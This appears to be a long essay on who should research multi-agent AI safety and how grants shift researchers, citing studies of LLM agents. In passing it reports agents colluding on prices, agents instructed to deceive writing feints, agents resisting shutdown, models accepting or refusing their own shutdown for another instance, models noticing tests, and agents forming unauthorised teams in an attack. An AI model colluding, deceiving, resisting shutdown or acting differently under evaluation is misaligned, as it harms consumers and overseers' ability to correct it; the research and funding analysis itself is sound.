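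Shoppers would welcome that outcome, but the same process would empty a fishery that the agents shared. Researchers in this field have therefore designed agents that account for how their own actions will change what the other agent learns. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", a 2018 algorithm by Foerster and colleagues, as an early example of work on helping learners reach better outcomes than mutual defection.

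The field's standard tests are social dilemmas, where each agent can gain at the group's expense. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point for each coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The pair does best if each takes only its own colour. Such tests measure how much reward the agents collect together and whether a cooperative agent can avoid being exploited by an uncooperative one. DeepMind's Melting Pot does the same for larger groups.

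Language models have made it possible to run these tests on agents whose plans people can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write their strategies as short Python programs, which people can inspect before running. Conventional agents in this field choose actions directly after millions of training steps, and their strategies are hard to interpret.

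They first checked whether models could understand such programs. They asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. It evidently followed the logic rather than recognising famous strategies by name. Most questions about agents are harder, though, because real opponents don't always cooperate.

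Agents running on the model Kimi K2 played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and each pair rewrote their programs ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it would help. Only the agents told to deceive wrote feints into their programs. They also tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't score substantially higher than the agents they played against. The agents told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and they did most of the copying of opponents' strategies.

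Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results are encouraging for the theory of program games, because models can apparently read and use each other's code well enough to play them. The results are weaker evidence about deployed agents, because the researchers ran ten games for each pairing on a single model, and companies don't have to publish the code of agents that negotiate for them.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning may know more than game theorists or economists about what to change inside an agent. If OpenAI is right that training agents to take assignments from a coordinator contributed to the Hugging Face attack, how to train agents for teamwork without leading them to form unauthorised teams is a problem in their field. However, their experience comes largely from small agents that learned everything inside a game, whereas a language model has habits from earlier training.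 Laboratories also need their skills to train single models by reinforcement learning, so a grant that attracts them is more likely to compete with single-model alignment for researchers than a grant to an auction theorist.

### Do small games predict what language models do?

The obvious objection to all three disciplines is that language models don't behave like the agents in small formal games. Perrault and Wilder, university researchers at Ohio State and Carnegie Mellon, provide some of the best evidence for this in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026). They wanted a way to find out why agents cooperate, a question the attack on Hugging Face had made urgent.

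Perrault and Wilder told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform where every instance paid 10 credits per round to keep running. An instance whose balance fell below zero would shut down permanently. The model then chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another instance. Perrault and Wilder varied what they told the model about the other instance, and whether future partners could see the model's choices.

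OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cared as much about another instance's credits as about its own if the other was described as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It was then offered a package in which it would shut down and the other instance would get 10,000 extra credits. It usually accepted if the other was its "continuation" and almost never if the other was its "fork", though the two descriptions differed only in that word. A theory about copies would have to treat the two cases alike, because in both the other instance had a copy of everything in the model's memory up to that point.

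Game theory's predictions were more accurate in other parts of the experiment, but not for every model. In theory, agents should be more generous when others can see what they do, because they may want favours later. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, did become more generous with credits and pleasant tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 barely changed, since it was already generous to nearly everyone. In theory, copies can also do well by cooperating because each can predict the other. Perrault and Wilder tested this by telling the models that the researchers would simulate the situation many times and judge each model by its average credits. Fable then favoured copies of itself, as predicted, while the other two became more selfish, even towards their copies.

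The simulation was also obviously artificial. Even before anyone told GLM 5.3 that it was in a simulation, 19% of its responses mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation. Perrault and Wilder warn that results from such simple settings may not hold elsewhere. They present the experiment mainly as a method for studying future models, which they expect to have more stable dispositions.

A defender of small games can reply that they are useful even when they predict badly. Perrault and Wilder needed game theory to know that publicity, prediction and concern for others are different reasons to cooperate, and that each can be switched on or off separately. They also borrowed from economics the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their explanations are. This helped because several of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes in behaviour left little or no trace in the reasoning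 summaries that OpenAI makes available. A result like the one on corrigibility is also useful without predicting anything, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe agents always make a safe group.

The pricing research is the best evidence that the small games sometimes predict well. Calvano and colleagues found collusion with Q-learning, and Fish and colleagues later found it with GPT-4 and then GPT-5.2. The result may have recurred because an agent in a market has little to do except set a price, and profit is easy to understand. Cooperation among copies of a model is less clearly defined, and a single word in the instructions can change how the model interprets the task.

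### Publishing, tools and the safety literature

Academic publishing is slow compared with the pace of model releases. Fish and colleagues finished the first version of their paper in January 2024 and were still revising it in August 2026. They had added GPT-5.2 as a check, but the main experiments still used GPT-4, so a regulator who waited for the final version would be reading mainly about a very old model.

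In practice, few people wait for formal publication, because researchers post early versions online. Economists posted the first version of the pricing paper more than two and a half years before Anthropic published its own pricing test. Perrault and Wilder posted their experiments about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Language models are also speeding up some of the theoretical work. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the outcome for every pair from a set of eight programs in a game where the programs can read each other's code. The researchers wrote some of the proofs by hand, an agent built on Claude wrote others, and software called Lean checked them.

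The complaint that universities reward new results more than maintained tools is harder to answer. A doctoral student can publish a paper on a new test but will get little credit for keeping last year's test running on every new model. There are exceptions, such as Axelrod, a free library of strategies built by volunteers and researchers. It allowed Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner to collect 239 strategies quickly, and they have released their own code as well. But a safety test that companies run before every release needs someone whose job is to maintain it, and a professor who depends on publications is probably the wrong person for that job.

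Academics who don't know the safety literature can also waste effort or choose questions that matter little to safety. An economist might study how agents set prices without asking whether the agents know they are in a test, and a game theorist might assume that agents have fixed goals when safety researchers have long worried that they don't. This is less of a problem where the fields already overlap. In 2014, two prominent alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and four coauthors published the best-known paper on programs that cooperate only after proving that the other program will cooperate too.

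The work on corrigibility shows what a mixed team can do by applying game theory to a question from alignment. Agrawal was at MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Ebadian was at the University of Toronto and had a fellowship from Pivotal, another research programme. Hammond works at the Cooperative AI Foundation and at Oxford. Good papers by mixed teams are easy to find, but economists working with other economists also write many good papers, so a list of successes can't establish that mixed teams do better.

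Mixed teams may also take more researcher time away from single-model alignment. MATS and Pivotal paid for the corrigibility work, and a researcher in a safety training programme could easily have spent those months on single-model alignment instead. The economists who studied pricing were much less likely to have done so. Funders who look for academics who already know the safety literature will tend to find people whom alignment teams would also like to hire.

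## How funders, governments and surveyed experts divide the work

Funders have to decide who should do research before they spend anything, because they have to say who may apply. In June 2026, five organisations made that decision for multi-agent safety when they jointly offered up to $10 million for research on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists the foundation's partners: Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of scientific research; Google DeepMind; Google.org, Google's charitable arm; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government.

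### The rules of the joint call

Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory projects, or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious ones, over one or two years. If every grant were the maximum size, the money would cover 33 exploratory projects or 10 ambitious ones.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners let universities, nonprofits and similar research organisations lead projects. Independent researchers can apply but need a nonprofit to receive the money. Companies can join projects only as partners, so a frontier laboratory can't win an award, although its staff could help a university that does.

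The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners divide the work more finely in the list of topics they won't fund. They exclude the alignment, interpretability and oversight of individual agents, and solutions that need one organisation to control every agent. The second exclusion leaves a firm to solve the problems of its own team of programming agents. Both exclusions fit their test of whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway. The funders also won't support training an agent to be more cooperative unless the researchers measure the effect on a whole system of agents.

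The funders also exclude research on "toy systems", such as repeated prisoner's dilemmas and simple auctions, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to frontier agents with tools and memory. This directly affects game theorists and economists. Conitzer and Oesterheld's charitable funds example would not qualify on its own. The Fish experiment used real language models, but its economists would probably have to explain how prices in such a simple market carry over to agents with real tools.

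The funders invite theoretical work on definitions of group agency that researchers can apply to real systems, and on mechanism design that discourages collusion. They also cite Agrawal and colleagues on agents that resist shutdown. But a theorist who wants funding will usually need a colleague who can run large groups of frontier agents, and alignment teams want to hire the same engineers. A call that accepted pure theory would probably draw fewer people from alignment but teach researchers less about the agents that companies sell.

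The funders' top priority is realistic test environments, which they expect the other projects to build on. The call only partly settles who will maintain them, because awards last at most two years and somebody else would have to keep an environment working after that. Schmidt Sciences also usually pays in one-year instalments that depend on progress.

The funders planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026 and don't appear to have published a list yet. Once they do, the winners' previous work will be better evidence than their job titles of whether the grants draw researchers from single-model alignment. A computer scientist who spent the last three years on AI debate is a loss to that field, but a colleague in the same department who spent them on auctions probably isn't.

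### Why a laboratory would pay outsiders

Google DeepMind says its part in the call supports a global network of independent researchers, which it considers necessary for safety standards that are transparent and work for everyone. Independent researchers may be better placed to do this work. A university can test Google's agents against a rival's without the antitrust questions the two companies would raise by testing them together, and other companies are more likely to trust the result.

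A less flattering explanation is that Google DeepMind doesn't want to spend its researchers' time on harms it has little commercial reason to prevent. A share of $10 million costs much less than building a large team. The call offers money but not access to unreleased models, so the company gives up nothing that outsiders couldn't get elsewhere.

These explanations are compatible, and comparative advantage would justify the same arrangement in either case. Google DeepMind does some multi-agent research itself, such as its work on markets of specialised agents. Paying outsiders also isn't good evidence that a laboratory is avoiding a subject. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British fund for alignment research, though it has many alignment researchers of its own. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI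 thought frontier developers were uniquely placed to do work that needs the largest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders could pursue ideas that didn't fit any one company's plans.

How independent the research is depends on the funding terms. OpenAI said its gift wouldn't affect which projects the Alignment Project picks. In the joint call, the partners consider applications together, and whichever partner pays for a project can propose extra conditions for it. The announcements give only a joint total, so applicants can't tell how much of the money is Google's.

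A university team that finds Google's shopping agents colluding with a competitor's has a reason to describe the finding gently if it needs Google's approval for next year's funding. Company support doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all supported the Fish experiment, which showed OpenAI's model keeping prices high. A funder could reduce the risk cheaply by naming who pays for each project, guaranteeing the right to publish and leaving the companies out of renewal decisions.

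A company can also influence research through the choice of questions. The funders want researchers to test and strengthen the existing systems through which agents communicate, including A2A, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. They argue that such systems become harder to replace as more people adopt them. The argument is sensible and also serves Google's interests, though researchers who stress-test A2A may well find faults that embarrass the company.

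### What governments have commissioned

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded an August 2026 assessment of the field by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. Their report offers a review and a framework rather than experiments, and draws on published research and consultation with people in industry. The institute kept the copyright, and the department doesn't guarantee the report's accuracy or commit to acting on it.

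For each risk they cover, Reid and colleagues identify who could act on it. An insurer can stop any of its own claims-processing agents, for example, but on the open internet it may depend on public infrastructure that doesn't exist yet. Reid and colleagues point out the risks that no existing organisation can handle, so that policymakers can judge whether to step in, but don't recommend policies.

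They leave several of the missing methods to researchers and standards bodies, including ways to evaluate groups of agents and to establish an agent's identity. Standards bodies matter here because a university can design a good identity system for agents but can't get thousands of companies to use it.

The British government supports multi-agent safety through ARIA, whose *Scaling Trust* programme studies how agents could make secure agreements with one another without intermediaries. The government's AI Security Institute has encountered multi-agent safety in its tests of Mythos 5, but its large research fund is for alignment.

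### An alignment fund that also wants economists

The institute set up this fund, the Alignment Project, in 2025. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund totalled more than £27 million, over three times as much as the joint call. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and the government planned a second round for the summer.

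According to Business Today, the fund's research covers economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Game theorists can clearly contribute to alignment. For example, debate works only if honesty is the winning strategy for the AI systems taking part.

Multi-agent safety and alignment draw at least partly on the same pool of economists and game theorists. Before 2025, it might have been safe to assume that a grant to an auction theorist who had never worked on alignment took nothing away from it. Now the theorist can apply to either fund, and if they choose the joint call, alignment may lose a researcher it was about to gain. A count of people who left alignment would miss this loss, because the theorist never joined.

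If a theorist chooses multi-agent work over an Alignment Project grant and the project has more good applicants than money, it can fund the next best applicant, and alignment loses only the difference between the two. If good applicants are scarce, alignment loses a whole project. The totals also don't show how many of the 60 projects went to economists or game theorists, and three would imply a much smaller overlap than twenty.

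The two funds also share some backers. Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project and runs the joint call, and the Australian department that paid for Reid and colleagues' report also supports the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety programme. A funder that supports both fields can move money between them even if no researcher changes subject. It is also best placed to notice when the same person applies for funding in both.

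### What the experts were asked

The best-known attempt to rank research topics in this area is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security, and 53 (about 10%) replied. Respondents rated only the topics they knew.

Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25.

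| Topic | Rank | Score | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems | 7 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| Safety and unexpected abilities in interacting agents | 11 | 17.63 | 7 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | 17 | 16.83 | 5–7 |
| Network effects and instability | 18 | 16.61 | 6 |
| Debate, for comparison | 32 | 14.35 | 10 |

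The multi-agent topics did well, but the ranking is fragile. If one of the seven raters of multi-agent evaluation had scored its importance two points lower, it would have fallen from 7th to 14th. The raters had chosen the subject as one they knew, and probably included researchers who work on it. The ten people who rated debate may have been a different group, so the table doesn't show that any group of experts preferred multi-agent evaluation to debate.

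The survey asked about spending $10 million on each topic, while the joint call spreads up to $10 million over four broad areas. The call does match O'Brien and colleagues' recommendation that funders pay for multi-agent test environments in the next two years.

The survey did not cover who should do the research, and its sample would have been poorly suited to that question. Of the 43 people who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy, which leaves four people for all other fields, including economics. Only one of the 43 worked mainly for a government.

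In late 2025, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about responsibility for dealing with AI risks. The experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds, in which they saw one another's reasons and could change their minds. They assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the public to be the most exposed to the risks.

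Being responsible for a risk is different from researching it, though. Saeri and colleagues based responsibility on who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose inaction would let the harm happen. A developer could meet its responsibility by paying a university to study its agents and then acting on the results.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, including staff from the main laboratories and several government institutes. Their priorities for agents in the economy include red-teaming groups of agents (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses). They also want better monitoring of deployed groups so that defenders can catch coordinated misuse. They considered safety practices for multi-agent systems less mature than those for some other aspects of agents.

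The contributors said responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. They also thought coalitions usually handle global risks better than single companies or countries. But they didn't say which group should do which research, and a consensus of this kind is unlikely to, because a hundred people from competing organisations can agree that a topic matters much more easily than they can agree on whose budget should grow.

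### Assigning one test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives practical guidance on choosing who should develop a test. It covers tests of single models, but its method also works for groups of models. A government institute can develop a test itself, develop it jointly with hired experts, or pay an outside group to develop it independently. The fourth option is for an AI company to develop the test. The method is to identify who is capable of the work, then choose the most suitable candidate among them.

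Take a test in which agents from two companies set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market, and suppose both models are already on sale. The eight criteria that Thurnherr and colleagues list give these answers:

| Criterion | What the pricing test needs |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Economists who can calculate competitive and monopoly profits |
| Secret information | None |
| Urgency | Moderate, since sellers already use pricing software, but a working method exists |
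| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak for developers and sellers, strong for competition authorities |
| Model access | Ordinary paid accounts with both companies |
| Cost | Low |
| Technical skill | An engineer who can run the agents and notice if they recognise a test |
| Ease of checking | High, because anyone with the same accounts can repeat it |

The researchers could run three markets: one with two copies of the first company's model, one with two copies of the second's, and one with a copy of each. With 20 runs of 300 rounds in each market and two sellers per run, the agents would make 36,000 pricing decisions. At a hypothetical ten cents per decision, that comes to $3,600, so almost all the money would go to salaries.

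Many groups could do this, including universities, nonprofit evaluators, government institutes and the two companies. The best candidate would be quick and independent. Economists who have already built such a market would be quick, and the companies aren't independent. The best choice is therefore to pay a university team that includes an engineer, preferably with public money. Thurnherr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about some tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, which outsiders have the skills to run without deep access. They would also consider requiring companies to develop their own tests that others can verify.

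The answer changes if the models are unreleased, because the economists probably couldn't get access to them. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that one group can develop a test and another can run it. The economists could build the market using public models, then hand it to METR or a government institute to run on the unreleased ones. This might take a few weeks of an evaluator's time instead of a year, and evaluators with that kind of access are among the people single-model alignment most needs to keep.

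Finding out why the agents collude would take deeper access, so for closed models the developer would usually have to be involved. Outsiders would also find the result hard to check, which is a reason for a government institute or an embedded evaluator to work alongside the developer's researchers.

Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria don't cover what work the chosen people would otherwise do. They favor whoever is fastest or most efficient, which for many multi-agent tests could be an experienced evaluator at METR or Apollo Research. A funder using only these criteria could give those few evaluators many tests that an economist and an engineer would have done slightly more slowly. To avoid this, the funder would need to add a ninth question about what work the chosen people would stop doing.

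## Whether grants move researchers from one field to another

A funder can ask grant winners what they would have worked on without the grant. The funder can then use a simple formula to turn answers such as "interpretability, probably" or "more work on auctions" into an estimate of what single-model alignment loses. The formula is hypothetical and does not come from a published study.

### What alignment loses

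Suppose a funder pays for $N$ researcher-years of multi-agent safety, and a share $d$ of them would otherwise have gone to single-model alignment. This is the displacement share. Each funded year also uses $m$ years of a supervisor's time that would have gone to alignment, and a supervisor's year there is worth $k$ times a researcher's. Alignment then loses this many researcher-years:

$$N(d + km)$$

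If a year of multi-agent work is worth $v$ years of single-model work, the grant produces the equivalent of $Nv$ years of single-model work. It does more good than harm only if $v > d + km$.

The 2026 joint call offers up to $10 million, which would fund 50 researcher-years at an assumed cost of $200,000 each. Suppose 20% of that time would otherwise have gone to single-model alignment ($d = 0.2$), and each researcher needs half a day of a supervisor's week ($m = 0.1$). If a supervisor's year is worth three of a researcher's, alignment loses $50 \times (0.2 + 3 \times 0.1) = 25$ researcher-years, 10 from the researchers and 15 from their supervisors. In a field of about 600 people, that is about 4% of one year's work, or 2% a year if the grants last two years. On these numbers, the grants are a net gain only if a year of multi-agent work is worth more than half a year of single-model work.

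The numbers for $d$ and $k$ are guesses, and the result changes a good deal with them. This table shows the loss in researcher-years when $N$ is 50 and $m$ is 0.1:

| | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| $d = 0.2$ | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| $d = 0.4$ | 25 | 35 | 70 |
| $d = 1$ | 55 | 65 | 100 |

Alignment loses five more researcher-years if $d$ rises by 0.1 or $k$ rises by 1. Unlike $d$, $k$ can exceed 1. If the supervisors are among the few people who can train new alignment researchers, $k$ might be 10, and alignment would lose 60 researcher-years to a grant that funded only 50. If the supervisors are economists who would never have supervised alignment work, $m$ is zero and the loss falls to 10.

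Supervisors matter even more if researchers are easy to replace. If someone 80% as good does the work each displaced researcher would have done, the researchers' part of the loss shrinks from 10 years to 2, and supervision accounts for 15 of the remaining 17 years.

The formula compares the grant with not spending the money, but a funder that supports both fields could have spent the $10 million on alignment. Suppose 40% of the people paid by an alignment grant would have done alignment anyway, and they needed the same amount of supervision. That grant would add $50 - 20 - 15 = 15$ researcher-years. The multi-agent grant would have to make up for those 15 years as well as the 25 it takes from alignment, so a multi-agent year would have to be worth more than 0.8 of a single-model year.

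### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

The most detailed evidence on how far funding shifts what scientists study comes from biomedicine. Researchers usually propose their own ideas to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but the NIH also issues targeted calls that set money aside for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff described the calls as a way to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants, and multi-agent safety is a similar gap.

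Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, looked at which scientists applied to which calls and inferred how much money they wanted in return for changing topic. This required a measure of how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm that scores the similarity of two documents $a$ and $b$ by the topics they share:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\, w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x} = \lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_j}}$$

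Here $\lambda_{j,x}$ grows with the number of times topic $j$ appears in document $x$, and $f_j$ is how common the topic is across all documents. Both documents' weights contain the square root, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score. Two papers are probably related if they discuss the same rare virus, but barely related if all they share is that they discuss patients.

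Myers studied 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, and the scientist applied in only about 5 or 6 of every 10,000. A call's similarity to the scientist's earlier work made much more difference than the money offered. In one version of the analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by about 17 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it by about 4. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

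A larger pot also attracts more competitors, which deters some scientists and makes money look less attractive than it is. Myers corrected for this by estimating how many rivals each scientist would have expected, based on how close other scientists' work was to the call. Without that correction, the estimated effect of money was about 2 in 10,000 instead of 4 in 10,000.

From these choices, Myers calculated that moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their earlier work takes about four times as much expected funding. For example, for a team that had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a close next project would be a dengue vaccine, also tested in monkeys, and an average one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. An outsider would see little difference between the two projects, but the team would want about four times the expected funding to prefer the second.

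Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, far more than the NIH's common grants pay. That essay came out before the final paper, so the figure is best read as a rough guide.

The NIH pays much smaller premiums than these. First-year awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than ordinary ones, or about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. A funder that offers 22% more to people who want 300% more will mostly attract those already working on similar topics.

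A grant call can produce good research even if it doesn't move anyone into a new field. Myers found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, and that this could more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

### Who is close to a multi-agent call

An experienced interpretability researcher is unlikely to leave interpretability for a two-year award, but an auction theorist is just as unlikely to leave auction theory. Whether a multi-agent call draws more from one group or the other depends on its wording, so the reluctance of interpretability researchers doesn't show that such a call takes almost nobody from alignment.

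Research under the joint call has to apply to frontier agents, so someone who already tests single agents for deception could write a proposal in a week, while an auction theorist would need far longer. If closeness to a researcher's existing work matters as much in AI safety as in biomedicine, the call will appeal most to alignment researchers who already work with agents.

The kind of research a call accepts can change how many researcher-years alignment loses. In a hypothetical example, two calls each pay for 50 researcher-years. Half the people who test single agents would otherwise have stayed in alignment, compared with one in twenty of the economists and game theorists. If one call requires experiments on frontier agents, and 30 years go to agent testers and 20 to economists and game theorists, alignment loses $15 + 1 = 16$ years, before counting supervisors. If the other also accepts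 theory, and the split is 10 and 40, alignment loses $5 + 2 = 7$ years.

Researchers can also win money for a new topic without changing their work much. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union and NIH health programmes, using descriptions of funded projects and the resulting papers. Funders' strategies clearly changed which projects they paid for, but had a more moderate effect on the research itself. The paper attributes this weaker effect to structural constraints on how scientists produce health knowledge.

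Something similar could easily happen in AI safety. A team that works on debate between two AI systems could truthfully describe its work as multi-agent and apply for a multi-agent grant. If the team then carried on as before, no research would have moved from alignment to multi-agent safety, though a table of grants would show several researchers changing fields. A funder can check for this by comparing the team's papers from before and after the award.

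### When the grant ends

Myers studied how a targeted grant affects its winner by comparing winners with similar applicants who lost. The NIH's structure made this comparison possible. Panels judge applications by scientific subject, but each application then competes for the budget of one institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good applications can therefore have different chances of funding because the institutes' budgets differ.

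Grant winners published more than unsuccessful applicants of equal quality, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Myers reported that both effects faded after four to five years. The awards in his data averaged about $400,000 in the first year and $1.9 million in total, which would last nearly five years at the first-year rate. So the effects seem to have faded at about the time the money would have run out.

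This is mildly reassuring for single-model alignment, since a researcher who leaves for a multi-agent grant may well come back. It is worse for a funder that wants to build a new field. A game theorist might spend two years studying how AI agents bargain, write good papers, and then return to auctions. The person who knew how to maintain the tests and code would then be gone. The funder would probably have to keep paying to retain the theorist, but the joint call's awards last two years at most.

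### Moving quickly, and what it costs

Scientists sometimes move quickly to new topics. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021) found that when COVID-19 appeared, researchers in every field made large jumps from their earlier work to study it.

But Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that papers have less impact when researchers move away from their earlier topics. This held across fields, career stages and kinds of funding, including during the pandemic. The study covered more than 25 million papers over 45 years, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025), and impact fell steeply as researchers moved further away.

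In the formula, this penalty would reduce $v$, the value of a year of multi-agent work, for researchers who come from distant fields. A grant that moves an interpretability specialist into the study of cartels takes a good researcher away from alignment and may give multi-agent safety a mediocre one. But citations also depend on reputation and contacts, and readers may take longer to find a newcomer's paper, so quality could fall less than citations do.

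The pandemic also shows that researchers can change subject because they think the new problem is urgent. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have had a similar effect on a much smaller scale. If five alignment researchers decided that month to study how agents cooperate and later won multi-agent grants, they don't belong in $d$, which covers only people who would have stayed in alignment without the grants. A funder that classified winners by their previous job would wrongly include them.

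### Higher pay instead of more researchers

Grants can also raise pay across a field, including for people who never apply for one. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists and engineers responds only slowly to pay, so much of any increase in government research spending raises wages. In US survey data, he found large pay increases for people in defence-related specialities, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. If the same were true of a call for multi-agent safety research, a funder expecting 50 extra researcher-years would get about 33 to 38.

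Other employers of the same people then have to pay more too. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article about a US plan for more research funding, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that got no federal money but had to match the higher wages for electrical engineers. The effect was limited to the skills the government was buying. According to the article, mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise in wages.

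Alignment groups could be in the same position as the computer manufacturers. A field of 600 people costing $200,000 each per year would have an annual budget of $120 million. If competition from multi-agent grants raised pay by 2% and the budget stayed the same, the field could afford about 12 fewer people, even if none of the 12 had received a grant. Some of them may be people the grant winners hired, though, so adding all 12 to the formula's result would risk counting some people twice.

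A 2% pay rise seems unlikely for ordinary engineers. Defence was a huge employer of aeronautical engineers, but a $10 million funding call is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on staff, and those companies set the pay for people who can run large experiments. Pay is more likely to rise for the few researchers who can supervise both multi-agent and alignment projects, because even a few new grants could leave several employers competing for the same person. Under the formula, losing these researchers would also harm alignment the most.

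A funder can avoid drawing some researchers from other fields by paying to train new ones. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) asked whether governments should support supply or demand. A research call adds to demand because it pays people to do more of a certain kind of work. A doctoral fellowship adds to supply, though the new researchers take years to train.

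### Students

Doctoral students have less to give up than established scientists, and many of them change fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Many of these moves were between related fields, such as from electrical engineering to theoretical computer science.

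Even at this stage, changing field puts students at a modest disadvantage. Xiang and colleagues compared applicants with similar grades and backgrounds who applied to the same programme in the same year. A change of field of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about the same effect as an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Students who changed field and enrolled also took longer to finish, and their rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower than that of students who hadn't changed. Their early papers were about as numerous and as widely cited as other students'.

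A recommendation letter from someone in the new field seemed to cut the admission penalty by about three-quarters, though this result was statistically significant only on two alternative measures of distance, not on the study's main one. A multi-agent programme could supply such letters cheaply by inviting economics undergraduates to spend a summer with its researchers.

Xiang and colleagues measured how often students change field, but not whether funding causes them to. A fellowship might lead a student to switch, or it might go to one who had already decided to. But if switching is easier for students than for established scientists, the same $10 million could probably move more students, and they might stay in the new field for their whole careers.

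Alignment loses a future researcher to a fellowship if the student would otherwise have chosen an alignment supervisor. Students also need supervisors for longer. With $m$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 3, alignment loses 1.5 researcher-years when someone who would otherwise have supervised alignment work supervises a doctoral student for five years, even if the student would never have worked on alignment. It loses nothing when an economist supervises an economics student.

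### From biomedicine to AI safety

AI safety researchers can probably move between fields more easily than the scientists Myers studied. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical lab equipment often costs more than $100,000. A researcher who moves from testing one language model to testing twenty needs more computing time but mostly the same software and skills.

The scientists Myers studied were also well established. Those who applied to targeted calls had published an average of 17 papers as first or last author, the positions that usually mark the main contributors in biomedicine. The number of people in technical AI safety roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least about half of those in the field in 2025 weren't there three years earlier. These newcomers had less time than Myers's scientists to build the expertise and reputation that make it hard to change fields.

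Both differences suggest that a grant could take more people from alignment than the biomedical figures imply, and that it could turn more outsiders into long-term multi-agent researchers, especially computer scientists who already train agents by reward. Economists and game theorists have academic careers much like those of Myers's scientists, in departments that hire and promote them for work in their own discipline, so the biomedical evidence probably fits them better than it fits alignment researchers.

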